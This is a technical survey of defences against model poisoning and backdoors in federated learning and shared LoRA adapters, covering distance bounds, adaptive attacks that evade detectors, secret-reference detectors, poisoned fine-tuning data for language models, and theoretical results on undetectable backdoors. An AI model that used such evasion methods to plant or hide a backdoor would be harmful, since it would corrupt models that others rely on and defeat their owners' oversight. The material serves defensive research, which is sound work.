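Security engineers usually assume that attackers know how a defence works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. A defender can keep the clean reference private, but an attacker may still be able to approximate it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) points out that someone who watches the same network traffic as an intrusion detector sees roughly the same normal data. A malicious client in federated learning is in a similar position because it has its own honest data and receives the global model every round. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists several known attack families that keep malicious updates within the spread of honest ones.

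### How far accepted updates can move a model

The detector still limits what such an attacker can do. Suppose a server averages $n$ updates, $m$ of them from attackers, and accepts only updates within a distance $r$ of a reference $c$. Attacker $i$ sends $c+d_i$, where $d_i$ is no longer than $r$. Compared with a round in which every attacker sends exactly $c$, the average moves by

$$\left\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}d_i\right\rVert\le\frac{mr}{n}.$$

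With 5 attackers among 100 clients and $r=1$, the attackers can cause a shift of at most 0.05 per round. Over 200 rounds the limit is 10, which they reach only if all five take part in every round and always push in the same direction. Without the detector, one attacker could cause the same shift in a single round by sending an update 1,000 units from the reference.

False alarms raise the limit on how far attackers can move the model. If the detector also rejects 20 honest clients in each round, the five attackers are among 80 accepted clients, and the limit after 200 rounds rises to 12.5. Krum adopts a single update instead of an average, so an attacker whose update is selected can move the model by up to $r$, not $r/n$. The owner of a maintained model is equally exposed if one malicious supplier provides every checkpoint. If each accepted checkpoint becomes the next trusted version, the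 model can move by 10 in ten updates.

The limit of 10 also applies only if nothing undoes the shift. If honest training undid 2% of the accumulated shift in every round, the shift would level off at 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. This may be realistic for damage to ordinary accuracy, which honest clients' data would tend to correct. Honest training corrects backdoors less because honest data doesn't contain the trigger. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoor attacks by several clients working together, cites a backdoor that still worked on 58% to 99.5% of triggered inputs, depending on the dataset, after 120 rounds of only honest updates.

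For attacks that aim at damage, *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) measures how much evading a detector limits the harm. The detector checks which input features drive a model's predictions and whether their importance has shifted. Unconstrained attackers reduced accuracy by 32.1%. Attackers who had to keep the feature importances stable reduced it by 12.3%, so the detector more than halved the damage even from attacks it missed.

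### When the reference learns from what it accepts

Some detectors update their reference as they go, which gives an attacker a second target. Kloft and Laskov analysed a simple case in which the reference is the average of $n$ remembered points and the detector accepts anything within $r$ of it. After the detector accepts a new point $x$, the reference moves to

$$c'=c+\frac{1}{n}(x-c).$$

A point on the edge of the region moves the reference by $r/n$. If $n$ stays at 100, an attacker needs 300 accepted points to move the reference by $3r$ and 500 to move it by $5r$. If the detector keeps every point, $n$ grows, so each new point moves the reference less than the one before. Starting from 100 points, a shift of $3r$ then takes about 1,900 points and a shift of $5r$ about 14,700. But a detector with unlimited memory also adapts slowly to legitimate changes, so a defender who uses one can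 expect more false alarms from drift.

Those numbers apply if the attacker supplies all the new points. If a share $\nu$ comes from the attacker and the rest are honest points centred on the original reference, the honest points pull it back harder the further it moves. The two forces balance when the shift reaches

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r,$$

which is $0.11r$ for an attacker with a 10% share and $r$ for one with a half share. Kloft and Laskov prove that limiting the attacker's share puts a ceiling on the shift, no matter how long the attack lasts. Their simpler result assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. A further one drops this assumption by limiting the false positive rate instead, since a reference that has moved far enough starts to reject honest points.

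The ceiling doesn't carry over directly to federated learning, because honest points in Kloft and Laskov's analysis stay in place when the model shifts. Honest clients start each round from the shifted global model, so they pull it back only if their own data opposes the shift.

### Distance and harm

A limit on distance is not enough to prevent harm, because harm also depends on the update's direction. Consider a hypothetical model that computes a score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and approves any input with a positive score. The feature $x_2$ is zero in all ordinary inputs and 20 when the trigger is present. An update that raises $w_1$ by 1 changes the score of nearly every ordinary input, and an accuracy test would probably detect this. An update that raises $w_2$ by 1 changes no ordinary score but adds 20 to every triggered one. Both updates lie at a distance of 1. Reducing the permitted distance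 to 0.1 still lets an attacker add 2 to every triggered score, while honest clients can change the model only a tenth as much per round.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of limit on CIFAR-10 in *Hammer and Anvil*, using a server that shortens any update above a maximum length. One malicious client among 20 installed a backdoor that worked on 90% of triggered inputs, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 88%. They found that one client was enough at every limit that still allowed useful training. In *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, a length limit was the weakest defence tested, with an average attack success rate of 68.5%.

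### An attacker who sees everything

The attacker in Fenaux and colleagues' experiments knows the server's method and all its settings, and sees every honest update before sending any of its own. Real clients rarely know this much. Fenaux and colleagues assume such a strong attacker because, as in cryptography, a defence that holds against it should also hold against weaker ones.

Defences can be divided into two types by whether they work best against malicious updates that deviate from the honest ones by a lot or a little. Outlier detectors and robust averaging rules work best against large deviations and miss small ones, which lie inside the accepted region. Removal methods work best against small deviations. A typical one fine-tunes the global model on clean data after each round, which erases weak backdoors but would have to damage the model to erase strong ones.

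Suppose a detector stops every backdoor with a deviation above 5, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with a deviation below 3. An attacker can still succeed with a deviation of 4. If the defender improved the fine-tuning to remove every backdoor below 6, the two defenses together would cover every deviation. Fenaux and colleagues therefore propose combining the two types of defense, and conjecture that some pairs leave no such gap.

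The CIFAR-10 results table shows how many malicious clients out of 20 the attacker needed. Multi-Metrics scores updates by three distance measures and keeps the best 30%. Median of means splits the clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group, and takes the median of those averages.

| Defence | Malicious clients, defence alone | Attack success rate | Malicious clients, with fine-tuning added | Attack success rate |
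|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97% | not defeated by 8 | 27% |
| FLAME | 2 | 56% | not defeated by 8 | 14% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 99% | not defeated by 8 | 36% |
| Limit on length | 1 | 90% | 4 | 68% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 85% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 1 | 87% | – | – |

The attacker defeated every defence used alone, including the removal method. A repeated version of median of means did no better than the original. The team designed attacks on six more defences but didn't run them, because they expected those defences to fail for the same reasons.

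Three of the combined defences held with 8 malicious clients out of 20, and they also held with uneven data across clients and with handwritten digits. This is probably the most encouraging result against an informed attacker, but the criterion for success is lenient. Fenaux and colleagues appear to count a defence as defeated only when the backdoor works on more than half of triggered inputs, so a backdoor that works on 36% of them counts as a success for the defender. The three combinations also reduced ordinary accuracy to between 75% and 80%, from about 85% without a defence, and they require the server to have its own clean data, here 2,000 images, or 4% of the training set.

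The combined defences may also not have faced the strongest possible attack. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on a detector is also the best attack on the detector plus fine-tuning, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that gets past the detector. They treat deviation as a measure of how firmly a backdoor is embedded, but backdoors with similar deviations may not be equally easy to remove. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, two backdoors installed by the same number of attackers differed by 23 percentage points in how often they still worked after a repair based on Neural Cleanse. An attacker who aimed for durability as well as a large deviation might do better against the combined defences than the attacker they were tested against.

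### Keeping the reference secret

Kerckhoffs's principle treats a cryptographic method as public but allows its key to stay secret. A detector can have something like a key if its decisions depend on data that only the server has.

Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, measured how much this helps. Their detector, SURA, uses ten clean, labelled images that the server keeps to itself:

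1. The server blends each client's update with a little of the round's average and applies it to the global model.
2. It takes 12 training steps in reverse, each of which makes the resulting model worse at classifying the ten images.
3. It measures how much the model's loss on those images has risen.
4. It rejects clients whose loss rose unusually far above the round's median, using a threshold set in earlier runs without attacks.

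The method relies on backdoored models losing their ordinary skills faster than honest ones under this treatment. In tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, 4 of the 20 clients were malicious. Without a defence, six standard attacks succeeded 99% of the time on average. SURA reduced that rate to 0.53%, rejecting 95.2% of malicious updates and 1.65% of honest ones.

Kim and colleagues then tested attackers who knew the method. These attackers could adapt the size of their updates, the direction, or both.

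| What the attacker adapted | Attack success rate, images secret | Attack success rate, images disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 0.37% | not reported |
| Direction only | 0.33% | 0.73% |
| Size and direction | 0.37% | 94.91% |

Ten images made the difference between an almost useless backdoor and one that nearly always worked. The attacker needed to know those images and be free to change both properties of the update.

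The server's choice of ten images matters much less. With three other random sets and no change to the threshold, the average success rate of the standard attacks was between 0.44% and 0.97%. This suggests that a server could replace the images regularly, though Kim and colleagues used the same ten throughout training. An attacker has almost no chance of guessing them, since there are about $10^{40}$ ways to choose ten images from the 50,000 in CIFAR-100's training set.

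However, an attacker may not need the exact images. Fenaux and colleagues expect, but didn't test, that an attacker's own clean data could replace the server's secret set against MASA, an older detector that also relies on unlearning. Kim and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, but that team designed SURA, and their attacker matches the one Fenaux and colleagues have in mind only if it also saw the honest updates.

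Secrecy also doesn't help if the detector is poorly calibrated. When Kim and colleagues moved SURA to a different model and to CIFAR-10 without adjusting it, the standard attacks succeeded 26% of the time on average, even though the ten images were still secret.

### Who runs the test

Obioma and colleagues' detector, FeRA, is designed to catch attackers whose updates resemble honest ones. The server runs 64 images through each client's model and measures how much the internal representations differ from the global model's, and how varied those differences are. Backdoored clients tended to show less variation than honest ones, perhaps because the backdoor has to produce the same response every round. One filter flags clients that show little variation, diverge from the global model and closely resemble another client. A second flags unusually large changes. Passing both filters is harder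 for an attacker than staying within a fixed distance of an average.

Both filters are necessary. One existing attack had a success rate of 95.5% against the first filter alone, and adding the second reduced it to 1.8%.

Obioma and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, which had a success rate of 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and between 0.12% and 0.46% on four other datasets. The attacker can't see other clients' updates. The attack combined four general ways of blending in, but they don't report optimising it against FeRA's own measurements. Its success rate never exceeded 0.46% on three datasets of handwritten characters, while ordinary attacks on datasets of this kind reached between 4.3% and 15.3%. An informed attacker can use an ordinary attack instead, so unless the settings differed, the adaptive attack wasn't the strongest one available. FeRA resisted this particular attempt at evasion,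 but a more determined attempt could do better.

Designers have little incentive to look for attacks that break their own detectors. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences in general, found that they almost never test against attackers who know the defence. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, which are both easy by current standards. *SoK* retested some of the defences on harder datasets and against adaptive attacks, and they performed substantially worse than the published claims.

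Results for the same defence can also differ widely between teams. On CIFAR-100, Obioma and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 9.5% against FLTrust, which compares clients' updates with one the server computes on trusted data. Kim and colleagues measured an average of 92.8% on the same dataset, and found that FLTrust also cut ordinary accuracy from 53% to 27%. In their tests, clients held very uneven data and the attacks began early in training, which may explain much of the difference. Both teams were independent of FLTrust's designers, but they were not entirely neutral because they were comparing it with their own detectors.

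An average over several runs can also hide failures that matter to a server operator, who gets only one run. In Kim and colleagues' tests of AlignIns, a detector that examines the direction of updates, one simple backdoor attack had an average success rate of 34%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. These figures are consistent with three runs in which the attack failed twice and succeeded almost completely once.

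Benchmarks from teams with no detector of their own are more trustworthy, and their results are mixed. In *BackDFL*, FLAME had the lowest average attack success rate, at 34%. But one attack with an optimised trigger succeeded at least 67.7% of the time against every defence on CIFAR-10, while several of the same defences kept its success rate below 10% on traffic signs when clients had similar data. The attackers in *BackDFL* and in Dao and colleagues' work lacked the full knowledge that Fenaux and colleagues assume, so a defence can fail these tests without facing an adaptive attacker.

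Experimental errors can make attacks, as well as defences, look stronger than they are. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for one optimised-trigger attack allowed pixel values that no real image can have. The attack became much weaker when they corrected this. Lian and colleagues found a flaw in research on attacks that split a trigger among several clients. Earlier studies had compared four attackers who each held a piece of the trigger with one attacker who held all of it, and credited the better result to the splitting. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, and splitting the trigger had much less effect. A detector's score against "distributed" attacks may therefore depend mostly on how many attackers the test included.

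### When no client stands out

Everything so far assumes that malicious updates come from malicious clients. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which every client is honest. Several organisations fine-tune a language model together by exchanging LoRA adapters, and each collects training examples from users or outside suppliers. If some of those users are attackers, poisoned examples can end up in every organisation's data.

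A detector that compares clients has nothing to find in this situation. Suppose client $i$ would have sent the update $h_i$, and its poisoned examples add the same change $b$ to every client's update. The average of all the updates is then $\bar h+b$, and client $i$ differs from it by

$$(h_i+b)-(\bar h+b)=h_i-\bar h.$$

If the poison affects every client's update equally, the backdoor cancels out when the detector compares the updates, and every client gets exactly the score it would have had without an attack. In practice the poison won't affect all clients equally, but any detector that treats the majority as clean will still use a reference that contains the backdoor.

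Zhao and colleagues tested this on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, using 25 clients that each had 10% of their examples poisoned. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on at least 78% of triggered questions in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. It worked on at least 74% in 13 combinations with Krum, and on at least 90% in 13 combinations with trimmed mean.

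Their remedy is to look for poisoned examples before training, since there are no malicious clients to find:

1. Each client computes the change that each of its own examples would make to one of the adapter's matrices, and converts these changes into frequencies, where poisoned and clean examples separate more clearly.
2. The client groups its examples by similarity and sends the server the centre of the largest group.
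3. The server groups the centres, averages those in the largest group, and sends the result to every client.
4. Each client groups its examples again with this shared centre included, and trains only on the examples that fall in the same group as the centre.

The method found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all 16 combinations. In the worst case, about a quarter of the examples it discarded were clean, but losing an example does far less harm than excluding a client. When the data contained no poison, the screening reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

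Clients whose own data is mostly poisoned need the shared centre, because their largest group of examples is the poisoned one. In one test, two unrelated attackers poisoned 70% of the examples on 60% of the clients, but clean examples were still the largest group overall. The clients found 11% of the poisoned examples without the shared centre and 99% with it. The method failed when poisoned examples dominated every client's data, so it still needs most examples overall to be clean, though most clients can have poisoned data.

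Zhao and colleagues tested their screening against an adaptive attacker, but the result is little evidence on whether it would miss a working attack. The screening found only 62% of the altered examples, but the backdoor worked on just 0.75% of triggered questions even without a defence. They argue that evading the screening inevitably weakens the backdoor. That may be true, but one failed attack isn't much evidence for it.

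A single client that trains on false data raises a similar problem. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns water treatment and supply, notes that a server can't tell from an update whether the data behind it was genuine. In its experiments, an attacker who falsified the data got past most robust averaging rules without tailoring the attack to them. FLTrust was the exception, because the server had clean data of its own. The paper proposes checking clients against physical invariants, relationships that genuine measurements must satisfy, so that the server doesn't need a clean dataset. Text has no such invariants, so organisations that train language models together would still have to screen their examples by comparing them with one another.

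## Can some poisoned updates escape every detector?

The detectors described so far missed some poisoned updates that a better detector might have caught. Two other limits apply to every detector. One depends on how much clean and poisoned updates overlap, and the other on how much computing the defender can do.

### The overlap between clean and poisoned updates

Suppose that clean updates follow a probability distribution $P$ and poisoned updates follow $Q$. Any detector, signature-based or anomaly-based, flags some set $A$ of possible updates, so its false positive rate (FPR) is $P(A)$ and its true positive rate (TPR) is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set. It follows that

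$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=Q(A)-P(A)$$
$$\le\ \max_S\,\lvert Q(S)-P(S)\rvert=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Even a defender who knew both distributions exactly could not beat this limit.

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for clean updates and higher for poisoned ones. A false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33. If the poisoned updates have a mean score of 1, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above that mean, and the detector catches only 9% of them. If their mean score is 3, the threshold is 0.67 standard deviations below it, and the detector catches 75%.

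| Distance between the averages | Total variation distance | TPR at 1% FPR | Rates at the halfway threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.38 | 9% | 69% TPR, 31% FPR |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.87 | 75% | 93% TPR, 7% FPR |

The detector reaches the total variation limit only when the threshold is halfway between the averages, where it raises far too many false alarms for most purposes. At a 1% false positive rate, no other way of using the same score would catch more than 9% of poisoned updates in one case or 75% in the other.

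A different feature might still separate poisoned updates from clean ones. Suppose clean updates move two weights in the same direction, up or down equally often, and poisoned updates move them in opposite directions. Either weight alone looks the same in both groups, but the sign of the product of the two changes separates the groups perfectly. Something similar happened with Lelle's adapters for the larger Qwen model, where a statistic of the weights did little better than chance but probing with phrases worked well.

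However, a feature can only reveal a difference that the updates already contain. The total variation distance between the scores of clean and poisoned updates is never greater than the distance between the updates themselves. That distance therefore limits every detector, and nobody knows what it is for real neural networks. It may not be close to 1, even though poisoned updates contain a backdoor, because honest training can leave the same weakness in a model. Even when the updates do differ, finding the difference may take more computing power than anyone has.

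### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers detectors with limited computing power. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

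They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model $\tilde h$ from the model $h$ that honest training would have produced. Formally, for every efficient test $D$,

$$\big\lvert\Pr[D\text{ flags }\tilde h]-\Pr[D\text{ flags }h]\big\rvert$$

must be negligible. This is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate again. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter $n$, which the attacker can raise for more security. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. A test with a 1% false positive rate would then catch barely more than 1% of backdoored models. The two distributions may still be far apart, so a defender with unlimited computing might succeed.

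The strength of the result depends on what the defender can see. If the defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model. The proof relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. These signatures are unrelated to signature-based detectors. Without the key, no efficient search will find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. A defender who can read the model's weights may still be able to detect the backdoor.

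The other result covers a defender who can see the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker runs the unmodified training procedure on unmodified data and tampers only with the source of those random numbers. For one kind of network, an efficient detector would also solve lattice problems that underlie post-quantum cryptography. For the other, it would solve the planted clique problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph. Cryptographers and complexity theorists widely believe that these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

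An undetectable backdoor doesn't necessarily give the attacker any special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's.

### Clients, datasets and adapters

Both results describe an attacker who delivers a whole model, as an outside supplier might. The usual sources of poisoned updates fit this description less well.

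Someone who publishes an adapter controls all of its training, including the random numbers. If a hub reads the weights, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do, the result about outputs no longer protects the attacker. The result about weights doesn't apply either, because its proof needs a layer that stays random, and ordinary LoRA training changes both of the adapter's matrices. A hub that only ran adapters on test inputs would be closer to the bank's position. Even then, the proof for outputs adds a signature check to the network as an extra component, and it doesn't establish that a low-rank change to an existing model could contain such a check.

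A malicious client in federated learning also controls its own training, but the server supplies the starting weights, so the client can't choose the random numbers that matter in the proof. The server normally sees the client's weights, and it can compare many clients over many rounds, while the theorem concerns a single model. These differences mean the theorem doesn't settle whether a client's backdoor can escape detection, but they don't prove that the backdoor must be detectable.

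An attacker who poisons a fine-tuning set supplies only data, and the model's owner runs the training. Goldwasser and colleagues thought backdoors planted this way would probably be detectable, because Tran and colleagues had found traces of them, but they did not prove it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker can't use labels alone to install a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for the defender to learn. The trigger rule determines which inputs activate the backdoor. If the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, and the trained model responds to triggers and ignores other inputs, then training has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a copy of the rule.

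Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was large. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly and the defender's 85% to 93%. The other rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and both sides' models were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

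The theorem covers reconstructing a backdoor's rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender has representative triggers with correct labels. The owner of a poisoned dataset has the triggers but doesn't know which examples they are. Kaneko also tried reconstruction without this knowledge, using an existing trigger-reconstruction method to propose inputs and the backdoored model's responses to label them. Each test backdoor required a set of strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many as with correct labels. With ten, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding. The theorem also excludes attackers who tailor the training inputs themselves to a secret.

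### Deeper networks

The 2022 result about weights covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this distribution gives the proof a clear definition of a clean model. Later researchers extended undetectability to arbitrary networks and language models with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Obfuscation is still impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues add that the honest models in this work must also contain obfuscated programs, which makes them rather artificial.

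Bogdanov and colleagues' own result covers deep networks and holds against a defender with unlimited computing. It requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses $n$ inputs to a much smaller number $m$. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Under these conditions, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about

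$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With a million inputs compressed to 100 numbers, this is 0.01, so any detector's true positive rate could exceed its false positive rate by only about one percentage point. The limit is nearly exact, because an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about this size.

A detector with unlimited computing power can find this backdoor, but can't use it as evidence of tampering because honest models of this type have the same weakness. They all contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, and such pairs are extremely hard to find. The attacker arranges the random numbers so as to know one of these pairs in advance, which hardly changes the model.

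This backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while barely changing the output, which might help a prohibited input pass as a harmless one. Unlike the backdoors in most adapter experiments, it can't make a chosen phrase produce a chosen response.

The evidence is less complete for modern networks with fully trained weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a backdoor that weight-based defences failed to find in experiments, but gives a formal proof only for an idealised setting. A full proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has. Anomaly-based detectors also lack this description and can only estimate the distribution.

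### Judging one input at a time

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the honest model on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
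4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can train a replacement model on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million, a sample of 10,000 inputs has a 1% chance of including a changed answer, so the replacement will probably learn the behaviour without the backdoor. The defender trains more replacements on fresh samples, takes the majority answer on the input being checked, and raises an alarm if the suspect model's answer differs.

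With unlimited computing power, the best possible defender loses with a probability roughly proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Here $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible way. If $d$ were a billion, the defender would reliably win only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a billion.

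A defender with limited computing power can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn models of the given type. For small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender has a faster method when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the questions needed to reach an answer for the input and raises an alarm if there are unusually many, since few ordinary inputs need that many. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can protect every model that a reasonably small circuit can compute.

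The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger could easily plant an undetectable backdoor. Real attackers usually do choose the trigger, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a run-time detector such as WeightWatch will work.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to remove any backdoor, for example by fine-tuning, without first deciding whether there is one. But in 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can rewrite any network, without changing its outputs, so that gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged, although the defender would notice that the weights hadn't changed.

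In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removal without detection to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. One of their methods works when the correct answers follow a nearly linear function. Suppose the correct answer for an input $x$ is $2x+1$, and the attacker has made the model answer 50 when $x=3$. The defender instead queries the model on two random inputs, say 5 and 9, and gets 11 and 19. The straight line through these answers gives the correct value, 7, at $x=3$.

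The model may be wrong on a few inputs, but the attacker can't predict which inputs the defender will query. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median, so an occasional bad answer does little harm. When there are many input variables, the method queries random points on a line through the input the defender cares about, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables. However, the method amplifies small errors, and in the basic version with 1,000 variables, the original model's error must be no more than 1/20,000 of the error the defender will tolerate in the final answer.

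The method makes no assumption about how the attacker built the model, and the defender can check its average accuracy with ordinary test data. But the defender must know that the correct answers have a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues give similar methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no variables, including shallow decision trees. They see these as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work for real machine-learning models. They also prove that if the correct answers have no structure, a defender who can only query the model needs about as much data to remove a backdoor as to train a new model.

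## Which kind of detector should a defender use, and when should both be combined?

The choice depends mainly on what the defender can compare an update with. An adapter hub can make examples of known attacks more easily than it can collect clean adapters covering everything honest users might upload, so a signature-based detector suits it better. The owner of a maintained model can repeat their own training on clean data to get the reference that an anomaly-based detector needs. A federated server usually can't do either, so it has to work with what the clients send.

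| | Adapter hub | Owner of one maintained model | Federated server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Adapter's weights, base model and stated task, but no training data | Trusted earlier version, clean data and training code | Clients' updates from this round and earlier ones, sometimes a few trusted examples |
| More suitable kind | Signature-based | Anomaly-based | Anomaly-based, with a limit on each update's length |
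| Main failure | Misses unfamiliar attacks | Flags clean updates as the model drifts | Rejects honest clients with unusual data, while small poisoned changes build up |
| What to recalibrate | Classifier and threshold | Clean reference | Reference and threshold |
| When | For each new base model, rank, training method or published attack | After every accepted update or change in training settings | Reference every round, threshold when the mix of clients changes |

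Someone who downloads a single adapter has more options than the hub. Public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to Lelle, far too many for a hub to imitate the training of each one. But a user knows the stated task of the adapter they want and can train a few clean adapters for it, on the same base model and at the same rank. Those adapters can supply a threshold for a signature-based detector or a small clean reference for an anomaly-based one.

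### When two detectors disagree

A defender who runs both kinds of detector needs a rule for cases where only one of them flags an update. Suppose a signature-based detector catches 98% of familiar attacks and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and flags 1% of clean updates. An anomaly-based detector catches 85% of both kinds of attack and flags 5% of clean updates. If the detectors flag shares $a$ and $b$ of some group of updates, independently of each other, then

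$$\text{flagged by either}=1-(1-a)(1-b),\qquad \text{flagged by both}=ab.$$

| Rule | Familiar attacks caught | Unfamiliar attacks caught | Clean updates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-based alone | 98% | 50% | 1% |
| Anomaly-based alone | 85% | 85% | 5% |
| Flag on either | 99.7% | 92.5% | 5.95% |
| Require both | 83.3% | 42.5% | 0.05% |

Suppose a hub checks 10,000 adapters, and ten of them contain unfamiliar backdoors. Flagging an adapter when either detector raises an alert catches about nine of the ten but also flags 594 clean adapters. Requiring alerts from both catches about four and flags only five clean ones. The hub could also use both rules, blocking adapters that trigger both detectors and inspecting those that trigger only one. It would then inspect about five poisoned adapters and 589 clean ones.

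These figures hold only if the two detectors' errors are independent, which is doubtful even without an adaptive attacker. If the signature-based detector also misses every unfamiliar attack that the anomaly-based one misses, flagging an adapter when either detector fires catches 85% of these attacks, no more than the anomaly-based detector alone. False alarms can also coincide, because an honest adapter trained in an unusual way may trigger both detectors. If the anomaly-based detector flags every clean adapter that the signature-based one flags, requiring both to fire gives a false positive rate of 1%, 20 times the figure in the table.

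An adaptive attacker deliberately makes the detectors' misses coincide by changing an update until it passes. If the defender requires both detectors to flag an update, the attacker only has to fool the weaker one. Acting on either flag is safer because an update then has to fool both. But the 92.5% figure no longer applies, because an attacker who finds a harmful update that passes both detectors can send it every time.

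Combining two defenses is most useful when evading one makes the other harder to evade. Fenaux and colleagues pair an outlier detector with fine-tuning for this reason. The benefit of a combination may not carry over to another model. On the small Qwen model, Lelle's weight statistic caught every poisoned adapter that the test phrases missed, but it helped little on the larger one.

### Measures that constrain one another

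MESAS, a detector for federated servers, was an early attempt to force this dilemma on informed attackers. In *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) chose six measures of each client's model: its distance from the global model, its angle to that model, the number of weights that increased, the variance of the weights, and the largest and smallest changes to any weight.

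The server needs more than distance and angle, because two opposite updates can match on both. For example, if the global model is (1, 1, 1), the updates (2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, 1) produce the models (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2), which both lie at a distance of $\sqrt{6}$ from the global model and at the same angle to it. The server can tell them apart by counting the weights that increased, because the first update raised one weight and the second raised two.

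For each measure, MESAS takes the median across clients and tests whether the values above it are spread in the same way as those below. If they aren't, it splits the clients into two groups and removes the smaller one. It repeats this until no test shows a significant difference. The method assumes that most clients in the round are honest.

In one test, nine of 20 clients were malicious but were not trying to evade MESAS. The backdoor worked on 62% of triggered inputs with plain averaging, 88% with FLAME and 2% with MESAS. When clients held very different data, MESAS again kept the rate near 2%, while every other defence in the comparison left it above 50%. Krauß and Dmitrienko then used their knowledge of MESAS, their own detector, to try to evade it. They could make poisoned updates look normal on four measures, but the updates then had an abnormal number of increased weights or an abnormal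 variance. In a few experiments they also disguised the variance, which greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, but they never disguised the number of increased weights at the same time.

Later tests by other teams were much less favourable. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) found that MESAS worked well when honest clients always outnumbered malicious ones, but that the model's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was too low when the server chose clients at random. The paper attributes this to instability caused by the interdependence of MESAS's measures, which was supposed to constrain attackers.

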